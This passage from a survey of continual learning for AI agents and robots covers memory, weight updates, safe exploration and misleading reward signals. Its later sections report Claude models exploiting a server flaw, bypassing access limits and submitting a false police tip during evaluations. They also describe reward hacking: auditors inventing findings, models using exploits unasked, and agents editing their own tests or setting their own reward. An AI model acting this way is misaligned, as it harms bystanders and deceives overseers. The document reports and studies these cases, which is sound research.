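| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone worked poorly, probably because many replies contain no correction. The combined method learned faster than either memory system with a shared model, but had almost no advantage with separate models. For the student alone, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions and the combined method needed 19.2. Sharing seems to help when users' preferences are compatible. If two students began with the same message but wanted opposite styles, a shared model could not satisfy both unless its input also identified the student.

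The experiment measured style, not whether the grading was correct. The paper's main text describes the student as someone trying to hide their use of AI, but the published prompt describes someone who wants to understand the homework and must not ask the agent to hide its help, so it is unclear exactly what the student's results measure. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious users could poison the training and that the weights could retain private information.

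Later research has adapted the method to other tasks. *HindSearch* (2026) uses hints to train agents that search for information, but applies them only to failed attempts and only to the words of the search actions.

### Situations that happen only once

Many methods for training language models, including the widely used GRPO, generate several answers to the same prompt and reward each one relative to the others. In live use, an agent gets one attempt at each situation, so it cannot find out how a different answer would have turned out. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a system designed for this constraint.

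CLaaS stores each attempt in a replay buffer and trains on random batches while the agent keeps working. It trains only LoRA weights and loads them into the running model. The best version uses self-distillation, in which a copy of the model guides the training after it is given feedback on the attempt instead of a demonstration.

The researchers tested CLaaS with an 8-billion-parameter model that had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to trick it into breaking them. The attacker had up to three tries in each scenario and adapted after each failure. The tested model faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program checked whether it followed the rules. The table gives average success rates over nine runs.

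| Method | Later groups, before training on them | All groups, at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| No learning | not reported | 27.2% |
| Past feedback added to the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The figures for later groups are a better test of learning than the final figures, which include scenarios from training. The figures for later groups show that what the agent learned from one set of attacks helped it resist others.

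Self-distillation worked much better when it reused each attempt. It ended at 75.2% when an attempt could stay in the buffer for 50 updates, compared with 45.3% when it could stay for only one. With REINFORCE++, a simpler policy-gradient method, performance improved as the limit rose to 25 updates but collapsed at 50, because the data had become too old for the current model. Cursor can discard old data because it receives millions of new requests every few hours, but an agent with only 100 experiences has to reuse them.

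The test was still easier than live use because a program checked every answer against the rules. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace this check with signals from the environment and from judge models. They measured forgetting only on earlier attacks, so the results don't show whether the agent got worse at ordinary requests.

### What the largest AI companies disclose

As of December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not publicly described any system that routinely updates the weights of their main language models from live use, though they may have one internally.

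Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement describes a deployed system. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, proposes extracting general lessons from users' interactions and training them into the model's weights. This is a research method, and Microsoft has not announced it as a product feature.

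A chatbot can remember its user without being retrained. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks up stored information and its weights stay the same, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. A company can also use live feedback to train its next model without changing the current one.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the slow adoption of routine weight updates largely to a lack of trust. Before allowing such updates, a company needs ways to protect private data, detect poisoned feedback, test for lost skills and undo a bad update. Many companies are starting instead with saved memories and revised instructions, which are cheaper and which people can read and reverse.

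## Lessons stored outside the model's weights

Suppose a coding agent tests a project with `pytest`, which fails because the tests need a database that only `make test` starts. The agent reads the error message, finds the right command and finishes the job. The next morning it runs `pytest` again because it hasn't retained the lesson. Its developers could train the right command into the model's weights, or store it outside them in the context window, a memory bank, the program around the model or its tools.

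When an agent's first command fails and `make test` works, the error message and the successful command stay in the context window, the text the model works from, so the agent keeps using `make test` until the session ends.

A memory bank keeps an agent's notes after a session ends. The agent saves a note, such as "in this project, run the tests with `make test`", and the software puts it into the context of later sessions. Some systems load a short file of notes every time, while others search a large store for notes that seem relevant. The search can miss a relevant note, and the agent can ignore a note in its context. A pilot study in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents with the correct fact in their context failed to act on it about half the time.

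The program around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input and carries out its commands. A developer, or the agent itself, can change this program so that it runs `make test` after every edit. A tool, which is a function the model can call, can also contain the right command. If the tool is named "run tests", the model can call it by that name and doesn't have to supply the command.

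A lesson built into a program or tool is hard to ignore, which becomes a problem if the lesson goes out of date. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the action that brings two markers together reverses between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level. In one run, it corrected the stored direction, then failed again at the next reversal. In the other two, the agent rewrote its script so that the agent had to supply the direction each time, and it found the right one within a few actions at the next reversal. Similarly, a test tool could read the current command from the project's settings instead of having a fixed one built in.

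### Learning from rewards with frozen weights

In in-context reinforcement learning, a frozen model reads a record of its past attempts and their rewards, and chooses better actions as a result. Its policy has the form:

π(a | o, ℓ, C)

Here a is the next action, o is the current observation, ℓ is the instruction, and C is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards, with a marker at the end of each attempt. The weights stay the same while C grows. If the cup arm's history contains two failed rim grips and a successful handle grip, the model can make a handle grip more likely for the next cup. Erasing the history returns the arm to its original behaviour.

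A model has to learn to improve from its own history. One method, algorithm distillation, records another agent throughout its reinforcement learning, then trains the model to predict each recorded action from everything before it. Later actions are usually better than earlier ones, so a model that predicts them well should also improve as its own history grows.

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to vision-language-action models in *VLRLA*. They froze Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model and added a small network between the part that interprets the scene and the part that produces movements. The network receives the robot's joint readings, its last movement, the latest reward and a compressed memory of earlier steps, and adjusts the scene description passed to the movement part. After training, they froze this network too, so only its memory changed during deployment.

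In simulation, the training histories came from attempts saved during ordinary reinforcement learning. For a real robot, each history joined one attempt from each of four stages, in order. The robot first worked alone, then an operator controlled the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, and finally all of it. The success rate rose from 35% in the first stage to 93% in the last.

The table shows average success rates on six simulated tasks that supplied training histories and six that did not. RoboTTT also adapts to recent experience, but the researchers gave it no rewards.

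| Method | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original π0.5 | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| RoboTTT | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| GRPO, which updates the weights | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% |

VLRLA's lead over GRPO on the training tasks comes entirely from one task, handing over a microphone, where VLRLA succeeded 78.9% of the time and GRPO 32.8%. On the other five tasks, GRPO was about one percentage point ahead.

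The researchers also used a simpler version of the system to test what the history contributes. When they erased the memory at every step, success stayed near zero. Normal runs start well above that, so the memory probably also holds information the robot needs about the attempt in progress. When they kept supplying only the first attempt's history, success rose once and then stayed flat. This is better evidence than the erasure test that the robot needs new experience to keep improving. Loading a history from an earlier run into a new run of the same task raised the initial success rate from about 55% to 70% on one task and from about 65% to 85% on another.

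The real robot had to put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. The original model succeeded in 21 of 45 attempts. VLRLA succeeded in 19 of 45 with an empty history, and in 22, 27 and 28 with one, two and three earlier attempts in its history. The trend is encouraging, but with so few attempts, the gain over the original model could be due to chance.

Another test isolated the effect of the reward. The robot had to put a power adapter onto "the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow one, and the robot could tell which was correct only from the reward. Success rose after the first attempt, so the robot was using the reward. But in every training history, the robot chose the correct plate from the second attempt onwards. It could therefore have learned only to repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one, rather than a general way of learning from rewards.

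### A planner and a policy that improve together

A robot's notes can help it avoid movements that its policy performs badly, but they can't improve the policy. ROBO-COP, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, combines notes with weight updates. For each attempt, a planner based on a large vision-language model writes a short program that can call scripted motions or the policy, π0.5. The planner then records what worked, for instance that a scripted motion grasps the red block more reliably than the policy does.

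The policy learns from the same attempts. The software splits each attempt into skills, such as picking up a cup, and keeps the successful skills even if the whole attempt failed. One judge model checks the execution log and another checks the video. When a controller model determines that the examples cover a recurring failure, the system fine-tunes a new version of the policy and tests it during normal work. It adopts the new version only if the target skills work, earlier skills have not gotten worse, and overall success has not fallen too far.

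A new policy can make old notes wrong. For example, a note against using the policy on red blocks may keep the planner from trying a new version that can grasp them. ROBO-COP marks such notes as unverified after each update so that the planner can test them again. It does the same after rejecting a new version, because the notes may describe failures of a policy that is no longer in use.

After 100 practice attempts on each of ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of held-out tests, compared with 64.8% for a system that had the same planner, tools and notes but never changed its policy. A third system, which fine-tuned the policy every 30 attempts and adopted every new version, reached 65.8%. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 new policy versions.

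Better policies may explain only part of the nine-point gain. On the four tasks where ROBO-COP kept the original policy, it did 5.5 points better than the frozen-policy system, even though the two differed only in their notes and past attempts. Each system learned each task only once, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

On three real tasks, with 50 practice attempts each, ROBO-COP raised held-out success from 38.3% to 50.0%. The entire gain came from one task, moving a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate, where successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20. Success stayed at 40% on the other two tasks. ROBO-COP rejected the new policy on one and never trained a new policy on the other, where success fell to 20% when the researchers forced an update. People still had to reset the objects between attempts.

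### Whether agents with memory improve

To measure what an agent learns from a sequence of tasks, researchers have to separate learning from the ability it started with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each agent twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the history delivered:

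gain = (average score with history − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent scores 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, the gain is 0.15/0.6 = 25%.

The tests cover six fields. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names. The fewer exploratory queries it makes, the higher it scores. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of the agent's lessons become wrong.

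The largest gain was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad that it maintained itself. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. A dedicated memory system can therefore do worse than keeping the full history in context, though newer models may use notes better. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

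Stored lessons can also make an agent perform worse than it did without them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

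The damage therefore came from repeated rewriting. Each revision can drop a detail or merge lessons that should stay separate. For example, the coding agent's note might lose the words "in this project" and become a rule to use `make test` everywhere.

More capable models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a larger set of puzzles without memory, reached 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. Keeping raw records worked better than summarising them. Agents that could do either mostly kept the raw records, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

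Memory helps when the same kind of failure recurs. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from 16 tasks raised the success rate on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. The method gave no clear gain on airline customer-service tasks, where few recurring failures remained. Lessons from failure can also be bad advice. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a lesson to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three unsuccessful explanations, even when repairs were still available. If many agents share a memory bank, a harmful lesson can spread to all of them.

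### The case for notes

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context, and detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the memories will fill the other half in 50 days. By then a new model may be available to take over the memories and compress them.

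People can read, correct or delete a note, and pass it to the next model. A weight update usually has to be repeated for each new model, but it can be reversible. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stores the update in a separate file that operators can subtract from the weights. This removes everything in the file, whereas deleting a note removes a single lesson.

The essay acknowledges that current models often write poor notes and proposes training them to write better ones. A fresh copy of the model would receive the notes and attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well both the copy that wrote the notes and the fresh copy did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

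Direct comparisons between updating a model's weights and putting information in its context have had mixed results. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tried updating a model's weights on a long document and then removing most of the document from its context. The updates recovered none of the lost accuracy. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a small model solved 40.8% of maths problems unaided, 59.1% after a weight update and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions in its context. But in the CLaaS experiments, where agents had to resist attempts to make them break rules, updating the weights through self-distillation did far better than adding past feedback to the prompt.

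### The case for changing the weights

Most of these tests involve lessons that use concepts the model already has. For example, a note about `make test` is useful to a model that knows what a software test is. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that deep new expertise, by contrast, has to be in the weights.

Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Somebody then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context and asks it to solve hard problems the books don't cover. Byrnes predicts it would fail. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another, so the model must understand matrices and matrix multiplication before it can understand eigenvectors. A language model processes its context through a fixed number of layers before it produces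 each token, which limits how many such steps it can take at once.

The model can write notes as it works, but Byrnes argues that these only add to the text it has to understand. For each new token, it has to work through the unfamiliar ideas again with the same weights. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so notes that meant nothing at first become clear. If she had her finished notes before the course began, she would still have to learn the subject.

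Critics of the essay reply that writing also lets a model reason through many more steps than its network has layers, because the first layer can read conclusions that the last layer produced as text. Training could also teach a model to write explanations that suit how it processes text. And many jobs, perhaps including much of AI research, may not require a new body of concepts as deep as linear algebra.

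Byrnes also doubts that algorithm distillation teaches a model to learn. A model trained on complete learning histories may have picked up the best strategy from the end of them, and need only recognise when to use it. To test this, researchers could cut off the training histories before the original agent reaches its best performance, then check whether the frozen model improves beyond the best performance in those histories. VLRLA's experiments did not include this test.

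*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a test that comes close to the linear algebra experiment. Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Given examples of Python code in its context, it solved some simple programming problems when it had 100 tries at each. One problem was to reverse a function that shifted letters forward by five places, which it did by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that a model can use an unfamiliar notation from context, but doing so is far from mastering a new field.

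An experiment that could settle the dispute would start with two copies of a much more capable model that had never encountered linear algebra. One copy would keep its weights frozen and have the textbooks, unlimited notes and plenty of time. The other would train on the same textbooks and on its own practice. Both would then try problems that require building new ideas on top of the books. If the frozen copy solved the problems as well as the other, Byrnes's claim would be wrong. If only the retrained copy succeeded, notes would not be a full substitute for weight updates. If both failed, the dispute would remain open, because the model or the training method might have been too weak.

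## The cost of trial and error in the real world

Before an agent can store a lesson in its notes or weights, it has to learn it, and in the real world that often means making the mistake. For example, the cup arm learns that a grip is bad by dropping cups.

### Why an agent has to try things

An agent that doesn't explore, meaning it never tests actions that currently look worse, can settle on a worse action and never find out. Suppose a robot arm succeeds 80% of the time when it grips an object by the handle and 50% when it grips by the rim. If its first two handle grips fail, which happens 4% of the time, and one of its first two rim grips succeeds, it will use only the rim from then on. Its estimate of the rim's success rate will settle near 50%, which is correct, so its prediction errors will average out to zero and it will get no evidence that the handle is better.

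Regret puts a number on the cost of such a mistake. Bowling and Elelimy compare policies from each situation the agent reached, while Gazi and colleagues compare average total rewards from the start:

regret = E[r₁ + … + r_T under the best policy] − E[r₁ + … + r_T under the learning agent]

The stuck arm loses 0.3 successes per cup, or 300 over 1,000 cups. An arm that tried each grip 50 times and then kept the better one would lose about 50 × 0.3 = 15, and it would almost always end up with the handle. Posterior sampling wastes fewer tries. It chooses each grip with a probability equal to the chance that the grip is the best one, given the results so far, so it tests the rim less often as evidence against the rim grows.

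Nobody can calculate the regret in a real deployment, because nobody knows how much the best policy would earn. Gazi and colleagues also warn that a method with a proven limit on its total regret may still perform very badly at the start. For example, the arm that tests each grip 50 times loses 15 successes, all of them in its first 100 cups. Such early losses hardly matter with plastic cups, but they do matter when each attempt is a decision about a different patient.

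### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot arm that drops a plastic cup can pick it up and try again, but if it pours boiling water over somebody's hand, no later success will reverse the burn. Many mistakes fall between these two, and whether the robot can recover from them depends partly on whether anyone is nearby to help. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) study failures that a robot cannot put right without human help, such as spilling water or knocking an object out of reach.

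The standard guarantees for trial-and-error learning assume that the agent can always return to a state and try again. Q-learning, for instance, provably finds the best action in every state if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, with suitable step sizes. An agent cannot keep trying actions after it has destroyed itself or the thing it was working on.

A hypothetical robot has two identical switches. One gives it a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other shuts it down permanently. If the robot could restart, it would need only one press to learn which switch was which. Without restarts, any learning rule has at best an even chance of getting the reward in at least one arrangement of the switches. After a wrong press, the robot's regret grows by 1 at every step, and more data can't help. To improve its chances, it needs outside information before the first press, such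 as a label on the switch, a warning from a person or the record of another robot.

Behdin and colleagues cite the lack of restarts in deployment as one reason to build agents that keep learning, but not being able to restart also makes trial and error more dangerous.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose the arm has a 0.1% chance of scalding someone each time it serves a hot drink. The chance of at least one scald in 1,000 drinks is:

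1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A robot arm that serves 100 hot drinks a day takes ten days to serve 1,000. Showing that it scalds people on fewer than 0.1% of drinks takes longer. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of serving n drinks without a scald would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 drinks. The arm therefore needs to serve about 3,000 drinks without a scald, which takes a month, before its owners can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If it scalds one person during the test, they need about 4,700 drinks in total. Testing on real people would also cause the harm it was meant to rule out, since an arm with a true rate of 0.1% would scald three people on average in 3,000 drinks.

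This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that neither the policy nor the conditions change. If the arm updates its weights every night, it tests thirty policies in a month, on 100 drinks each. A hundred attempts without a failure show only that a policy's failure rate is below about 3%.

A fleet can collect the evidence faster, but it also has its first accident sooner. At the pace of the 96 phone-packaging robots, which finished about 24 attempts a minute, 3,000 attempts would take about two hours. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of serious failure, the fleet would average one serious failure about every 42 minutes.

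### Limits built into the objective

Designers could simply give the arm a large negative reward for a scald. But if a scald costs 100 points and a served drink earns 1, the arm can still come out ahead by working faster and scalding someone occasionally. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a separate limit on failure instead. In Li and colleagues' version, the agent has to:

maximise R(π) subject to C_H(π) ≤ ε

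R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. C_H adds up the chances of failure over the next H steps and gives less weight to later ones:

C_H = p₀ + γ_risk·p₁ + γ_risk²·p₂ + … + γ_risk^H·p_H

Here p₀ is the chance of failure at the current step, p₁ the chance at the next, and so on. If the chances are 1%, 2% and 4%, and γ_risk is 0.9, the risk is 0.01 + 0.018 + 0.0324 ≈ 0.06. A limit of 0.05 would rule this out.

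One common way to enforce the limit is an adjustable penalty, which rises when failures exceed the limit and falls when they don't. The penalty rises only after the agent has failed too often, so the finished policy may stay within the limit even though the agent exceeded it many times while learning. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) describes a method intended to keep a robot arm's expected damage below the limit at every step of learning. The method predicts how each change to the policy, or to the force the arm may use, will affect safety.

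*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a related guarantee. If the first policy is safe, safety violations stay within a set bound throughout training, with high probability. If it is unsafe, they shrink towards that bound. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, so the trials on physical robots tested the finished policies but not the safety of the training.

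Final scores can hide safety violations. In the simulations in *CAPSULE* (2026), a method with an adjustable penalty broke a hopping robot's safety limits more often than any other method, and it earned more reward because it did so.

Constraints can greatly change what an agent learns. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) compares two trained policies for a robot designed to work on the Moon. The policy trained with all its constraints exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, while the one trained without the softer constraints exceeded it 13.92% of the time. The fully constrained policy broke none of its hard limits in 5,000 test episodes. The same arithmetic as for the hot drinks puts the rate below about 0.06% per episode, though only on the simple terrain used in the test.

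### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or changes the forbidden ones. It doesn't have to learn from failures, so it can protect the robot starting with the first attempt. One design replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second for moving a full cup and the limit is 1, the arm moves the cup at 1 metre per second.

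*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a shield of this kind on a seven-joint robot arm and a humanoid. The shield substantially reduced violations without measurably harming ordinary performance. A shield can still allow some violations if its model of the robot is inaccurate. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports close to zero violations throughout training, but warns that fast movements may still cause small violations because the model leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

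*ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve the policies of real robots, uses a simpler safeguard. The researchers confine each robot to a range of positions and movements large enough for the task. If the robot crosses a limit, the attempt ends as a failure and an automatic reset begins.

All these safeguards depend on designers listing the dangers in advance. A speed limit, for example, will not stop the arm from setting a hot drink at the edge of the table, within a child's reach.

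### Staying near a policy that works

Designers can also start from a policy they trust and let the agent depart from it only gradually. Physical Intelligence's RL token method, for example, penalises movements that differ much from those the large model proposes. This approach protects people only if the trusted policy is safe where the robot now works, and it may keep the robot from finding a much better method.

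*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a test on a real race car. The researchers recorded about ten minutes of driving, or 25,000 steps, and trained a cautious starting policy on the recording. The car then improved to near-optimal driving and met its safety constraint throughout learning. With more pessimistic assumptions, it met the constraint more reliably.

Li and colleagues add a recovery policy, used only to avoid failures, to the policy that performs the task. They record people completing the task, escaping from near-failures and deliberately failing. From these recordings they train both policies and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. During practice, the model estimates the risk of failure for every action the task policy proposes. If the risk is above a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead.

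In tests, a Franka arm using this method had to push fragile objects without hitting a wall, push objects past a moving obstacle and play football within set boundaries. Failures that needed human help fell by 73.1% during learning, and performance rose by 11.3% on average. The method would still cause about 27 such failures for every 100 under ordinary learning, which may be acceptable when a failure breaks a glass but not when it injures someone.

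The researchers also prove that these corrections can speed up learning if the recovery policy nearly always chooses a safe action and safe actions have a higher advantage than risky ones. The second assumption fails when the risky action is a useful shortcut, such as sliding a glass close to the wall.

### People at the controls

An operator can take over when a robot is about to do something irreversible, but may react too late. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 25 more actions in the half-second a person may need to respond.

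Each human takeover also provides information about risk. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict when a person would take over control of a robot hand with 16 movable joints. The hand can use this prediction as a warning and learn to avoid an accident without first having one.

*UniIntervene* (2026) replaces some human takeovers with automatic ones. The researchers tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a memory module into a computer and folding a towel, and measured both success and the share of human intervention. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached an average success rate of 89.67% on five real tasks. People still had to take over, mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states.

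*UniIntervene++* also notes that the earlier system learned its recovery behaviour before practice and then left it unchanged. As the task policy improved, it reached new kinds of failure that the recovery behaviour did not cover. Li and colleagues' recovery policy could have the same problem. They freeze it during practice because they have too few recorded failures to keep training it.

A low rate of human intervention may mean that the robot rarely gets into danger, or that the operator has stopped paying close attention. Researchers therefore need to count interventions and failures separately.

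### Making the mistakes in simulation

In simulation, the arm can spill a thousand hot drinks without hurting anyone, but it can learn to avoid a danger there only if the simulator reproduces it. Behdin and colleagues list friction, mass, sensor noise and delays between sensing and movement among the things simulators often get wrong. The robots in a study by As and colleagues could get worse when they began learning on real hardware, so a robot may most need a shield or an operator in the first hours after it leaves simulation.

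### Who pays for the mistakes

When a laboratory robot breaks a cup, the laboratory pays for the cup and benefits from what the robot learns. In other settings, the people harmed by a mistake may not be the ones who benefit from it. Gazi and colleagues describe clinical trials that gradually assign more participants to the treatment that has worked better so far. Later participants benefit from the results of earlier ones, who were more likely to get the worse treatment. Total regret adds up everyone's losses, so it does not show how those losses are split between earlier and later participants.

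Health apps that learn online also have to avoid annoying their users. An app that sends too many messages while it explores may lead a user to delete it, which ends both the help and the learning. Combining data from many users can shorten the early period when the app makes poor choices for each new user, but it pushes those choices towards what suits the average person.

Participants in a trial can agree to take part, but bystanders usually can't. A recent case involved software being tested, not software learning from its deployment. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data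 behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits in a web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A robot's safety shield has the same kind of gap if it limits speed but doesn't account for the edge of the table.

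Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a false tip on July 18, but the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

An agent that learned from its results could repeat a harm that its outcome signal did not measure. If an officer spent an afternoon on a false tip from the agent, the signal would not include the lost time, so the agent would not learn to stop. Its designers would have to add a constraint to protect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

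## Outcome signals that teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a coding assistant shows a programmer 100 suggestions in a day, and she accepts 30 of them. After an update, the assistant hides the suggestions it is less certain about. It now shows 40 a day, and she accepts 20. The acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but she gets a third fewer suggestions that she can use.

The update hid 60 suggestions, ten of which she would have accepted. As with Cursor Tab, she may still prefer the new version because it interrupts her less. The acceptance rate can't show which version she prefers, because it leaves out the suggestions the assistant didn't show. An assistant that offered one obvious suggestion a day could score 100%. The number of accepted suggestions is also unreliable, because the assistant could double it by splitting every suggestion in two.

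Reward hacking means scoring well on the learning signal without doing what the designers meant it to measure. A score can also mislead for other reasons, and each of these needs a different check.

| Problem | Test case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is a poor proxy for success | The assistant hides suggestions that would have helped | Have programmers judge the finished work without seeing the acceptance rate |
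| The agent can tamper with the signal | A coding agent edits the tests that grade its code | Run the original tests on a machine the agent cannot reach |
| The agent changes the people or data that later judge it | Half of an assistant's users dislike it and leave, so approval rises from 50% to 100% | Ask new users to rate the same answers |
| Luck looks like skill | A company picks the best-scoring of 20 equally good policies | Score the winner again on fresh attempts |

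### Auditors that invented problems

A proxy reward can fail even when it seems close to the goal. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, then tried a yes-or-no reward with target models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

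Two changes helped. A judge compared two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each one alone, and half of the training used targets with nothing planted in them. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could train this way because they knew which targets had nothing planted in them. A deployed agent usually works on cases where nobody knows the answer, but its owners could mix in some known cases, such as code known to be sound for an agent that looks for bugs.

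Hacks can also carry over to new situations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Asking a model to cheat tests its ability to do so, but operators of a deployed agent also need to know how often it cheats unasked.

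### Agents that can reach their own score

An agent that writes code to pass one badly chosen test has exploited a poor proxy. If it rewrites the test instead, it has tampered with its reward. Better tests would fix the first problem but not the second, because the agent could rewrite those too.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested both problems with four small games, each containing a loophole. One game used a proxy measure, one let the model tamper with its reward, one let it evaluate its own work, and one had a loophole that depended on the context. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

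*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model had complete control of its score. After each answer, the software asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number to train it. Zhong repeated this 60 times, with 600 training steps and the same prompt order each time. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one took on the identity of a party loyalist, and one praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks.

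Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model could set its own reward without breaking into anything. But the project shows how little stops a model with that access from raising its reward without doing the task better. A deployed agent that grades its own work, or that can edit the file containing its ratings, has the same weakness. OpenClaw-RL uses a separate judge model, so the agent doesn't control its reward directly, though it may still learn to write answers that the judge overrates.

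### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that influence their own targets. If D(θ) is the data that appear when a system uses the settings θ, the system's average error is:

error(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over outcomes z from D(θ)

The settings appear twice, because they determine both the prediction and the outcomes it has to match.

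Suppose a bank charges higher interest to groups it considers risky, and the higher interest makes some borrowers default. In one group, the true default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. The bank begins by predicting 10%, and 15% of borrowers default. It retrains on this result and predicts 15%, after which 17.5% default. Further rounds move the prediction toward 20%, where it settles because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the prediction. The bank's predictions would never settle if each extra percentage point in the prediction added more than one percentage point to the default rate.

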